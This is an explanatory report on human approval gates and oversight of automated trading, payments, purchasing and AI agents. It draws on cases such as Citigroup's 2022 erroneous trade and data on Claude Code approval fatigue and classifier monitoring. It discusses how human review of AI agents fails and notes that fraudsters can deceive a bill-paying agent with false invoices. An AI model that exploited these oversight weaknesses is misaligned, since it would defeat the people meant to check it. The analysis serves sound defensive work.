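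Once a system has stopped, the pressure is to restart it too soon. It is no longer adding to the loss, but the firm loses business every minute it is idle, so the people who run it have a reason to believe they have fixed it before they have. Article 15 addresses one version of this problem by requiring an algorithmic trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay disabled until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

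Whoever approves a restart needs to see an explanation of the fault, a test of the repair, and a comparison of the firm's positions with its records. Restarting with a few small orders is a sensible extra precaution. If Knight had stopped the router, put the old code back on all eight servers and then tried one flagged order for 100 shares, the router would have kept trading after the first 100, and staff could have seen the fault at little cost.

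### Is a strategy harder to approve than an order?

Approving a strategy instead of each order saves time, but a strategy is much harder to judge. An approver can usually judge a single limit order in seconds because its maximum cost is known. A strategy is a rule for producing orders that nobody has seen yet, in markets that may behave differently from those of the past.

Knight's history supports this objection. Before the market access rule took effect, its compliance department discussed the firm's controls with business and technology staff, and they concluded that the controls were sufficient. The review largely confirmed that existing controls worked as intended and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The FCA found that compliance staff at some firms lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how algorithms traded, and that some firms using other companies'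 algorithms poorly understood how those companies had developed them. An AI agent is also harder to review because a language model may respond differently to the same instruction on different days.

However, the approver does not have to predict every order. Tests can provide evidence of how the program behaves, including in past periods of market stress and, under the EU regulation, at twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Limits bound the loss if the tests missed something. The customer with $100,000 may not know whether the agent's strategy is good, but can still decide whether to risk $40,000 on it before checking again.

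This reply is convincing only if the tests are realistic and the limits can actually block orders. Some firms in the FCA's review ran simulations that were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions, and Knight's $2 million limit did not block any orders. Size limits also do not catch a program that manipulates prices with small orders, and some firms considered this danger more when reviewing completed trades than when testing the algorithm. An approver can ask for a test for this before release, when refusing approval would only cause a delay.

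## Do people check what they approve?

A signed approval prevents a mistake only if the person giving it reads the screen. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm who meant to sell $58 million of shares clicked through two warning screens and released orders to sell $196 billion.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a Citigroup trader who wanted to sell European shares to offset part of the risk from a client trade, which had left the bank exposed to share prices. The order screen had separate fields for a dollar value and a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the program built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

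The trader did check the total, in a field that normally multiplies the number of units by the index's last closing price. The price data were missing that morning, so the program multiplied by −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, so they carried on, although other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 came from hard blocks, which stop an order outright. The other 646 came from soft blocks, which show warnings the user can dismiss. One button dismissed all 646, and the trader could press it without scrolling. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom and, because of the missing data,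 gave no amount.

At ten words each, the warnings would have taken about half an hour to read. The trader dealt with this pop-up and the next in less than a minute.

The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed the value of the remaining 291 orders as about $196 billion. That was about 3,400 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked "OK". The screen was short and its figure was correct, so clutter is a poor explanation for this click. The trader had already checked the total once and seen the expected number, which may have made another confirmation seem like a formality.

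Other automatic controls limited the damage. An algorithm split the orders into small pieces to sell over the day, and the system suspended 242 of them as they ran. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest at 9:10. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The Financial Conduct Authority fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

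The staff whose job was to watch for such errors did not catch this one. A desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about oversized orders and did not escalate them, much as Knight's staff had left 97 emails unread. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the mistake while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. A separate risk screen showed that the desk had sold $800 million more than it held, and the figure was growing.

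A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk got one, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the incident. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed one extra zero, the basket would have been $580 million, which would pass the new hard block and trigger only the soft warning at $100 million. A hard limit must allow the largest legitimate trade, so it will always let some smaller errors through, and a firm still depends on someone reading a warning to catch those.

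### How often people approve an agent's requests

Figures for large numbers of users come from programming. In its original default setting, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, does most of the checking.

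If 97 in 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine. Measuring attention requires planting bad requests and counting how many of them reviewers stop.

The software vendor Hyrax reports that in a test run by Anthropic, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands disguised as ordinary ones, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. A classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

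Hyrax treats the decline as a measure of approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Many may have read the command without recognising the danger, which the disguise was meant to hide. A screen that stated the command's effect in plain words would have helped those testers more than a rest.

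Users also reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve the rest by reflex. That may be right, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which is seldom a reason to reject a single request.

These percentages do not apply directly to trading. A command is technical text whose effect may be hard to see, while a share order consists of a few facts and a cost in dollars. A customer whose agent trades once a week will also never answer 50 requests in one sitting, but someone who approves an order every ten seconds at a trading desk will reach 50 in just over eight minutes, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a more useful warning for the desk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it built the classifier and promotes auto mode as a way for its agent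 to work longer without interruption.

### Habit, trust and rarity

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Approvers learn from each harmless request that clicking "approve" is safe. Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues measured this in a 2014 experiment, *Harder to Ignore?*. Participants answered the same pop-up repeatedly until its text changed. Those who had seen it many times were about a third as likely to respond to the change as those who had seen it only a few times. The decline among Anthropic's testers was similar in size.

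Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even the first request of the day. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag. They also followed its wrong recommendations when reliable instruments contradicted it. Someone reviewing an AI agent's order is in a similar position, because the agent has already recommended the order and can produce fluent reasons for it.

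Both problems get worse when the thing people are looking for is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task modelled on baggage screening, in which people looked for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Bad orders may be rarer still. If one request in 1,000 is bad, an approver sees 999 good ones for each, which is nearly three hours of work at ten seconds a request. Approving everything unread gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. Now suppose a careful approver catches 70% of the bad requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the good ones. In 1,000 requests, that person refuses about ten good ones and, on average, 0.7 of a bad one:

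0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 9.99) ≈ 6.5%

About 14 of every 15 refusals are therefore mistakes. Colleagues who have to resubmit good orders will complain, and the approver will learn that refusing is usually wrong.

If one order in 1,000 is bad, a desk with 2,000 orders an hour receives two bad ones every hour, while a customer who approves one trade a week receives one about every 19 years. The customer has little reason to be bored by the requests, but also gets no practice at recognising a bad one.

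### Approval by several people

Banks have long tried to solve this problem by adding a second or third person. Citigroup used three people for a payment to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, in August 2020. The Second Circuit, a US appeals court, describes the case in its opinion *In re Citibank* (2022). Citibank, which is part of Citigroup, collected Revlon's loan payments and passed them on to the lenders. On the day of the payment, it had to send the lenders interest and move about $894 million of principal into an internal account. The interest came to $7.8 million, according to Lake (2025) in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*.

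The easiest way to do this in the bank's software was to enter a full repayment of the loan and then divert the principal. Under "six-eye" approval, a "maker" entered the payment, a "checker" reviewed it, and a senior manager gave final approval. All three let the payment through, and the bank paid off the principal with its own money, three years before it was due.

Jesse Furman, the trial judge, found that all three had misunderstood the software in the same way. They believed that filling in one field would keep the principal inside the bank, when the software required three. The program warned that funds would leave the bank but gave no amount. The warning would have appeared for the correct payment too, because the interest was supposed to leave.

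Citibank noticed the error the next day, but the managers of about $500 million refused to return it. Judge Furman ruled in their favour, but the Second Circuit set aside his judgment in September 2022. The bank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

In April 2024, two Citigroup employees failed to notice that a payment entry was for $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) reports that four payments totalling $280, meant for a customer's account in Brazil, had become stuck after a sanctions check. The bank's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand in a rarely used back-up program. The program's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. A second employee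 checked and approved the entry, and the bank credited the customer with the $81 trillion. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes later, and the bank reversed the entry within hours. No money left Citigroup, which told Lake that it could not have made a payment of that size.

Suppose one person misses 30% of bad requests. If a second person also misses 30%, and the two make their mistakes independently, the proportion that passes both is:

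0.30 × 0.30 = 9%

Two people who share a screen, a training course or a wrong belief do not make independent mistakes. If the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, four-fifths of those errors get through:

0.30 × 0.80 = 24%

Paying a second person then reduces the share missed from 30% to 24%. A third person who also catches a fifth of what the others miss reduces it to about 19%. Two people can even miss more than one would alone. If the first becomes less careful because a colleague will check the work, and starts to miss 40%, the two together miss 32%.

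The Revlon payment fits the second calculation better than the first, because all three people who approved it had the same wrong belief, so the second and third checks added little. The person who caught the $81 trillion credit was looking at account balances instead of the payment form, and Citigroup's trader found the 2022 mistake on a risk screen instead of the order screen. Giving the second approver different information may therefore help more than adding a third approver. For a payment, that information could be the original invoice or the account's balance after the payment.

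These cases cannot show how often approval by several people fails, because a colleague who stops a bad payment rarely makes the news. Gandel and Franklin found a partial count in an internal report. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can compare Citigroup's record with other banks'.

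### Can a weak check be worse than none?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require people to supervise software used in government decisions. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the supervising these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed software look safe enough to adopt. When the software does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

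Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the software at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

Going by Anthropic's test, if the classifier stops 89% of dangerous commands and a person then stops 13.6% of the rest, about 9.5% get through, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. If a company leaves out the classifier because a person must approve every command, about 86% get through. The harm Green describes comes from this kind of substitution, when a firm or regulator believes that an approval step lets it do without a stronger control.

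Green's argument applies less fully to trading. A person whose benefits depend on a government algorithm usually cannot refuse to deal with it, whereas a customer chooses to connect a trading agent and can disconnect it. Much of Green's evidence also concerns subtle judgements, such as whether to trust a prediction about a defendant. Noticing that a $450,000 tip is too large is easier. And even if the customer doesn't read requests carefully, a gate still stops a thief who doesn't have the customer's phone from approving anything.

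The point about blame does apply to brokers, since a broker can use even a careless approval to argue that the customer made the decision. Green's demand for evidence would also be reasonable for brokers. Before relying on customers' approvals, a broker could run a trial that deliberately includes unsuitable orders and publish the share that customers refused.

### What might make people read

The most obvious remedy is to ask people less often, for example by using mandates. The testers' performance fell over a session, which supports this, but only indirectly, because the people who answered the most requests may have differed in other ways.

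Highlighting the unusual part of a request should help when the approver would otherwise have to search for it. Instead of 711 lines, Citigroup's first pop-up could have shown one line comparing the basket's value with the size of the client's trade. But showing the right number is not always enough, as the trader's response to the $196 billion confirmation shows.

Stronger designs make the approver do something before continuing. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested several ways of drawing attention to changed text in a pop-up, and more people responded to the change when the design also made them wait before dismissing the pop-up. Participants answered an artificial pop-up with no money at risk, so the result is better evidence for the principle than for any particular length of delay.

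A wait can also come before the machine's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 participants choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to wait for its advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to make their own choice first. Taken together, these designs led people to accept bad advice less often than designs that simply displayed the advice with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a broker that used them could lose customers.

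A five-second delay on each of 2,000 orders an hour adds 2.8 hours of work to every hour of trading, so a desk could use such delays only for its largest or most unusual orders.

Typing the amount is promising if the person types what they intend before seeing the order's amount, so that the software can compare the two. In 2022 the trader would have typed $58 million, and the software would have compared that with the $444 billion order. The employee with the stuck payments would have typed $280. Citibank's staff would have typed about $7.8 million as the amount that should leave the bank for Revlon's lenders, when the software was preparing to send more than a hundred times as much. ESMA's suggestion that traders retype an order before overriding a soft block is weaker, because someone can copy a wrong number from the screen without thinking. Neither method helps a customer who has asked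 an agent for "a portfolio of AI companies" and has no particular amount in mind, but that customer could type a maximum instead.

A firm can also make bad requests less rare by planting harmless ones. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage scans. Planting ten orders among 1,000 would raise the share of bad requests from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and would let the firm measure what proportion each approver catches. The software would have to ensure that a planted order could never reach the market.

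None of these experiments compared a fingerprint or face scan with an ordinary button, so they don't show whether a biometric step makes people read more carefully. It takes a little longer than a tap, which might help. But many people unlock their phones the same way dozens of times a day, so it is already a habit, and a face scan can succeed before the person has read anything. A broker that wants both careful reading and a signature could ask the customer to type the intended amount first, and request the fingerprint only if that amount matches the order.

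## How often do the technical checks fail, and do they reduce fraud?

A fingerprint or face check can accept the wrong person, which is called a false match, or reject the right one, which is called a false non-match. Since no two scans are identical, the phone scores how closely a new scan resembles the enrolled one and accepts any score above a threshold. A higher threshold stops more strangers but also rejects the owner more often. Designers usually favour keeping strangers out, since an owner can try again.

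### What the standards allow

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set limits for federal agencies' online services. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) set the pass marks for laboratories that certify fingerprint and face readers. A private broker can choose devices that meet these limits, but neither document requires it to.

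| | NIST | FIDO certification, depending on level |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | At most 1 in 10,000, for every demographic group | Under 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 in the laboratory |
| False non-matches | Under 5% (recommended) | Under 7% or 5% |
| Fakes accepted | Under 7% (recommended) | At most 15% or 7% for each type of fake |

NIST's earlier limit on false matches was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

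At FIDO's less demanding levels, the laboratory confirms only an error rate of 1 in 100, and the manufacturer must supply its own test data for 1 in 10,000. This is probably because the smaller laboratory test uses 25 people, who form only 300 pairs, too few to measure an error that happens once in 10,000 comparisons. The larger test uses 245 people, who form 29,890 pairs. FIDO's table and text disagree about which levels need the stricter laboratory result, but the table matches these test sizes and is more likely to be right.

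A rate of 1 in 10,000 means that if 10,000 strangers each picked up someone else's phone and tried their own finger once, one of them would get in on average. Each extra enrolled finger gives a stranger another chance. With five fingers, the rate becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000

The FIDO Alliance caps this combined rate at 1 in 10,000, so a reader needs a rate of about 1 in 50,000 for each finger to be certified for five fingers.

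These limits apply to a stranger who makes no effort to look like the owner. A separate test covers fake faces and fingers. The laboratory tries 14 types of fake, and a reader at FIDO's higher levels may accept up to 7% of the attempts with each type, which is 700 times the false match limit. Besides a usable copy of the face or finger, a thief would need the owner's phone, which is why NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device. NIST also requires face systems to detect fakes, recommends the same for fingerprints, and bans voice comparison.

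Some attackers bypass the camera and feed false image data directly into the software. In 2026, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, added criteria for detecting these attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

A biometric check can correctly identify someone who did not mean to approve an order. A phone's front camera may capture its owner's face while they are doing something else, so NIST does not accept a face scan as evidence of intent to authenticate unless the person also takes an explicit action, such as tapping a button. NIST also generally requires a separate scan from the one that unlocked the phone. A broker that followed both rules would avoid approvals that succeed before the customer has looked at the order.

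### Ten thousand approvals

If phones wrongly rejected 3% of 10,000 genuine customer approvals, 300 would fail on the first try. If the second try also failed 3% of the time, independently of the first, nine approvals would still be blocked.

In practice the second try is more likely to fail, because whatever caused the first failure, such as a wet finger or a dim room, is usually still there. Some people also have more trouble than others every day. Suppose the 10,000 approvals come from 100 customers who make 100 each. If the phones refuse 95 of the customers 1% of the time and the other five 41% of the time, there are again 300 refusals. After a second try, about 85 remain, and 84 of them come from the same five people. Those five fail both tries on about one approval in six, while the other 95 rarely do.

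Fingerprint readers tend to have more trouble with worn or dry fingertips, which are common among older people and manual workers. Face recognition accuracy can vary with age, sex and skin tone. The standards do less to prevent unequal refusals of genuine users than unequal false matches. NIST's limit on false matches applies to every demographic group, but its 5% figure for refusals is only a recommendation and is not set group by group. The FIDO Alliance offers an optional test in which a reader must refuse fewer than 6% of genuine attempts in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups.

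The two kinds of fairness can conflict. NIST requires one fixed threshold for everyone because it considers changing the threshold for each group infeasible. If one group has too many false matches, the manufacturer can raise the threshold to protect it, but every group will then face more refusals. A better sensor or matching program can reduce both kinds of error.

### The fallback

A customer who fails the phone's biometric check needs another way to approve, and NIST requires services to offer one that does not use biometrics. NIST also requires the device to wait at least 30 seconds before each further try after five failures in a row, or ten if the system can detect fakes. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, the device must switch the biometric check off.

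On most phones the alternative to the biometric check is a PIN, which can be weaker. NIST allows four-digit PINs and up to ten wrong guesses in a row. A thief with ten random guesses would find a random four-digit PIN once in 1,000 times, while a stranger's single try at the sensor should succeed once in 10,000. With six digits, which NIST recommends, ten guesses would succeed only once in 100,000. But relatives and colleagues may know the PIN from watching the owner enter it. The broker usually cannot tell which method the customer used, because the verification flag in a passkey signature is the same for both.

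The five customers in the example would enter their PINs far more often than anyone else, so other people would have more chances to see those PINs. A second device that the broker has registered in advance, such as a security key, is a better fallback than a PIN if the customer keeps it away from the first device. If a help desk can approve orders by phone, anyone who can answer its staff's questions can get an order approved.

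### Compulsory face checks in Vietnam

Since 1 July 2024, Vietnam has required individuals to pass a biometric check for any electronic transfer above 10 million dong (about $400), or once their transfers in a day exceed 20 million dong, according to Deposit Insurance of Vietnam's *Enhancing Confidentiality and Security for Digital Bank Customers* (2024).

Việt Nam News' *Banking scam cases dropped sharply after biometric authentication application* reports early figures from Phạm Anh Tuấn, head of the payment department at the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank. In August 2024, customers' losses to fraud were 50% below the earlier average, and the number of accounts receiving fraudulent money was 72% below it. VietNamNet reports that fraud cases also fell by half, to 700, while daily transactions stayed above 25 million, so fraud did not fall simply because people made fewer payments.

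It is less clear which months the earlier average covers. Việt Nam News gives the first seven months of 2023, a year before the rule. Vietstock's *Fraudulent accounts drop by 72 per cent after biometric authentication campaign* (2024) mentions only "the first seven months' average". A 2024 average would include July, when the rule was already in force, so the true fall may have been larger. If the average is from 2023, other changes during the following year could have contributed to the fall. In either case, the average is compared with a single month, and the figures come from the institution that made the rule.

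The count of 700 also seems low. If it covers August, it amounts to about one case in 1.1 million transactions, while banks in Europe report about one fraudulent credit transfer in 50,000. Fraud may be rarer in Vietnam, but the Vietnamese figure more likely leaves out many cases.

At the same time, the central bank and the Ministry of Public Security were working together against payment fraud, according to VCCI News' *Banks and Police Collaborate to Combat E-Payment Fraud* (2024). Banks also enrolled 26.5 million customer accounts in under a month. Biometric Update's *Vietnam* puts the total at about 38 million by mid-September, including nearly 4 million e-wallets.

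Enrolment may have reduced fraud as much as the check on each transfer. Criminals often receive stolen money in accounts rented, bought or borrowed from other people, and Tuấn told VietNamNet that the rule was meant to stop this. A criminal who controls such an account cannot easily move a large sum out of it when the bank asks for the registered owner's face. This would explain why the number of receiving accounts fell further than customers' losses. It would also protect some victims who willingly approved a payment to a fraudster, since they would have passed their own face check and the payment would have gone through.

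### What European payment data show

European figures cover more countries and a longer period, and they separate payments made by thieves from payments that thieves persuaded the account holder to make. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), covers payments from 2022 to 2024 in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Reported fraud rose by 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

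| 2024 | Credit transfers | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €2.5 billion | €1.3 billion |
| Fraud as a share of payments, by value | 0.001% | 0.033% |
| Share of fraud in which a fraudster deceived the payer, by value | 74% | 8–9% |
| Average fraudulent payment | €2,155 | €76 |
| Share of losses borne by users | About 85% | 38% |

Strong customer authentication, the European rule that requires two kinds of evidence from the payer, seems to work well for cards. Card payments that passed it had lower fraud rates than those that did not. Fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication, than when the payment stayed within one country.

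The ratio of 17 probably overstates the protection from authentication. Someone with a list of stolen card numbers will look for shops that don't require authentication, so Europe's checks may have pushed some fraud outside the EEA. Foreign purchases also differ from domestic ones in other ways, such as how easily the police can find the seller. Even so, stolen card details are the largest source of online card fraud, and a thief who has only those details cannot pass a check on the owner's phone.

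The pattern is reversed for credit transfers, in which the payer instructs a bank to send money to another account. Authenticated transfers had higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB point out that banks tend to authenticate larger and riskier payments and may skip the check for safer ones, such as a monthly payment to the same landlord, so the higher rate does not mean that authentication causes fraud. A payer deceived by a fraudster will also pass the check, and that fraud is then counted among authenticated payments.

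Fraud in which the payer was deceived into sending the money made up 65% of the value of credit-transfer fraud in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Based on the published totals, its value rose from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other credit-transfer fraud, including payments made with stolen log-in details, fell from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion. Deceived payers therefore accounted for the whole increase, and for about 44% of all reported payment fraud in 2024.

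In such a scam, the caller may pose as the victim's bank and say the money must move to a "safe" account. The victim opens the real banking app, sees the true amount and payee, and approves with a real fingerprint. Dynamic linking ensures that the bank sends what the victim approved, but the victim is wrong about why the payment is needed. EBA (2025) reports that newer frauds often take this form or target payments that are exempt from authentication. Generative AI makes the impersonation more convincing, according to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*, a summary of European Payments Council research.

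Users bore about 85% of credit-transfer losses in 2024, mainly because deceived payers usually bear the loss. But the EBA and ECB caution that the law no longer treats an authenticated payment as automatically authorised, so a bank or broker could lose a dispute even with a valid fingerprint.

One remedy is to give payers more information before they approve. Since 9 October 2025, most banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account and warn the payer if the two names differ. The check can expose a false "safe" account, but it does not help a victim who expects to pay the person named.

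The first figures since then do not show a clear improvement. In the second half of 2025, euro-area payment fraud was 8% higher than a year earlier, at €1.9 billion, and credit-transfer fraud rose by about 15%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). In Cyprus, 70% of credit-transfer fraud cases involved deceived payers, up from 59% in the first half of the year, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). But the name check was compulsory for less than half of the second six months, and the total value of payments may have grown too, so it is too early to say whether the check works.

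A fraudster can also deceive an AI agent that pays bills. If the agent accepts a false invoice and prepares the payment, the owner may approve it with a genuine fingerprint because the request comes from their own agent. To catch the fraud, the owner needs evidence from outside the agent, such as a warning that the company has never paid this account before.

### The Bybit theft

Professional signers can make the same mistake. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several authorised people had to sign each transfer from the wallet. They signed this one believing it was routine, but the data they signed did something else.

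Each signer needed a trustworthy display that generated its contents from the data being signed. Stronger cryptography would not have helped, because the signatures were valid. Adding signers who relied on the same misleading display would not have helped either.

### When the gate stops working

An approval can fail even when the customer and the order are both genuine. The customer's phone may have no battery or signal, the notification service may be down, or the broker's server may have crashed. If a company's staff all log in through one outside identity service, an outage there can stop every approver at once, so having a second approver doesn't provide a backup.

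When an approval gate stops working, it can either block every order until it works again (failing closed) or let every order through unchecked (failing open). Failing closed is clearly better for most buying agents. Suppose an agent orders $20,000 of packaging a day and the gate is down for four hours. If the gate fails closed, some orders are delayed until that afternoon or the next morning, which costs almost nothing unless stock is about to run out. If it fails open, an order for ten times the usual quantity or a payment to a fake supplier could go through without anyone seeing it. Failing open also gives thieves a reason to cause an outage.

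The choice is harder for a hedging system. Suppose a fund buys $10 million of shares, and the gate fails and blocks its program from selling futures to offset the risk. If the market has an annual volatility of 16%, it typically moves about 0.4% in an hour, so an hour's delay exposes the fund to a gain or loss of around $40,000. In a fall like the Flash Crash, the loss could be more than ten times that. But if the gate fails open, nothing limits a faulty hedging program unless the broker has separate automatic controls.

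A mandate for the hedge, signed that morning, avoids this choice. The broker already holds the signer's public key, so it can check the mandate during an outage without contacting a phone or an identity service. The hedge goes ahead within the mandate's limits, and everything else waits. The people who can use the kill switch also need a way to reach it when the normal log-in is down.

Software can also fail open without anyone noticing, much as Citigroup's order screen kept working without its price data. A program may go ahead with an action when the approval service doesn't reply. It should instead refuse the action if there is no reply, the service returns an error or the request has expired, and the firm should test this by deliberately switching the service off.

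When the service is restored, the delayed requests all arrive together. For a desk with 2,000 orders an hour, a two-hour outage leaves 4,000 requests, or about 11 hours of reading at ten seconds each. Six approvers have six hours of combined reading time every hour, and new orders already take 5.6 of them, so clearing the backlog would take about 25 hours, or nearly four trading days. Most of the prices would be out of date long before then. The desk should let the old requests expire and have its programs propose new orders at current prices.

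## How do approval gates perform in purchasing and logistics?

People have much more time to approve a purchase than a trade, because the price of goods such as cardboard boxes usually holds for weeks, while a share price can move as a customer unlocks a phone. A bad purchase approval can still be expensive, because someone has to make, move and pay for the goods.

### From forecast to payment

Suppose a food company uses 1,000 boxes a day and its supplier takes ten days to deliver. The company also keeps 3,000 spare boxes in case sales rise or a delivery is late. Its software reorders when the stock falls to:

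(1,000 × 10) + 3,000 = 13,000 boxes

The software proposes an order for 20,000 boxes at 50 cents each, or $10,000, which then goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Software estimates how many boxes the company will use | None |
| Proposed order | Software chooses the supplier, quantity and date | None |
| Approval | A manager signs the order | None until the software sends it |
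| Acceptance | The supplier agrees and starts making the boxes | High if the boxes carry the company's name |
| Delivery | The warehouse counts the boxes and stores them | Return freight, if the supplier takes them back at all |
| Invoice | Software compares the bill with the order and the delivery | Low, because the company has not paid yet |
| Payment | The bank sends $10,000 | Often the full amount, if the money went to a thief |

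The order becomes costly to reverse when the supplier accepts it, so the approval has to come before the software sends it.

The comparison at the invoice step, which accountants call a three-way match, catches a bill for 25,000 boxes when only 20,000 arrived, but not an order that was wrong from the start. If the software orders 200,000 boxes by mistake and the supplier delivers them, the order, the delivery record and the invoice all agree. The match also does not check whose bank account is on the invoice, so a change of account needs its own approval.

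Each day that a manager delays approving the order for boxes uses up 1,000 spare boxes. If sales and delivery go as forecast, the company can wait three days before it runs out. A company whose approvals usually take a day can reorder at 14,000 boxes instead of 13,000. The extra boxes cost $500, and if storage and finance cost 20% of that a year, the gate adds about $100 a year. For urgent orders, the company needs someone on call who can approve them, because when a production line has stopped because it needs a spare part, an hour's wait may cost more than the part.

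### Three hundred orders a day

If the software proposes 300 orders a day and each takes 30 seconds to approve, one person spends 2.5 hours a day approving them. Approving only the largest 10% takes 15 minutes. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the company's spending is in those orders. If the 30 largest orders average $20,000 and the other 270 average $400, the person approves $600,000 of the day's $708,000, or about 85%, in those 15 minutes.

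A fixed sum, such as $5,000, is a safer trigger for approval than "the largest 10%". If a fault inflates 60 of a day's 300 orders, someone who reviews only the largest 30 will miss at least half of the inflated ones, whereas a fixed sum holds every order above it. Neither rule stops a program that keeps repeating a $400 order, which requires a mandate with a daily spending cap. The first order placed with a new supplier should also require approval, whatever its size, because it may add a false company to the buyer's records.

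The approver could also check a random 5% of the small orders, about 14 a day, which would take seven minutes. If 20 of the 270 were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. The company would still have sent most of the wrong orders, but it could start cancelling them that day.

In thirty seconds, a reviewer can compare a quantity with last month's but can't find out whether the company still sells the product that goes in the box. Someone who reviews all 300 orders in one sitting is also likely to become less attentive, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 requests.

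### Signed orders for controlled drugs

US law already requires pharmacies to use an approval gate when they electronically order strong opioids such as oxycodone and fentanyl. These are Schedule II drugs, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets the rules for its Controlled Substance Ordering System (CSOS), which covers Schedules I and II, the most tightly controlled groups. A named person signs each order with a private key, and a DEA digital certificate links the key to that person and to the pharmacy's registration.

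The Federal Register (2005) gives the DEA's reasons. The agency wanted to know who had placed an order, prevent that person from denying it later, and detect any change to the record. It concluded that only digital signatures backed by such certificates met all three criteria.

The signature covers the whole order, including the supplier, the drug and the number of packages, so it is more specific than dynamic linking in European payments.

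Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for storing and using a private key for digitally signing orders*, only the certificate holder may use the key. The holder may not make back-up copies, so a multi-device passkey would not comply. The holder must report a loss or theft within 24 hours of confirming it, and the DEA's certification authority then revokes the certificate.

The check on the signer's identity is weaker. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for systems used to process digitally signed orders* accepts either a password or a biometric check to unlock the signing key, and requires another only after ten minutes of inactivity. An employee who signs something every five minutes could work all morning after entering her password once. If she left her desk for a few minutes, someone else could sign with her key and the system would not detect it. The rules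 make her responsible for preventing this. The Code's *Digitally signing the prescription with the individual practitioner's private key* is stricter, requiring two-factor authentication when doctors sign electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs.

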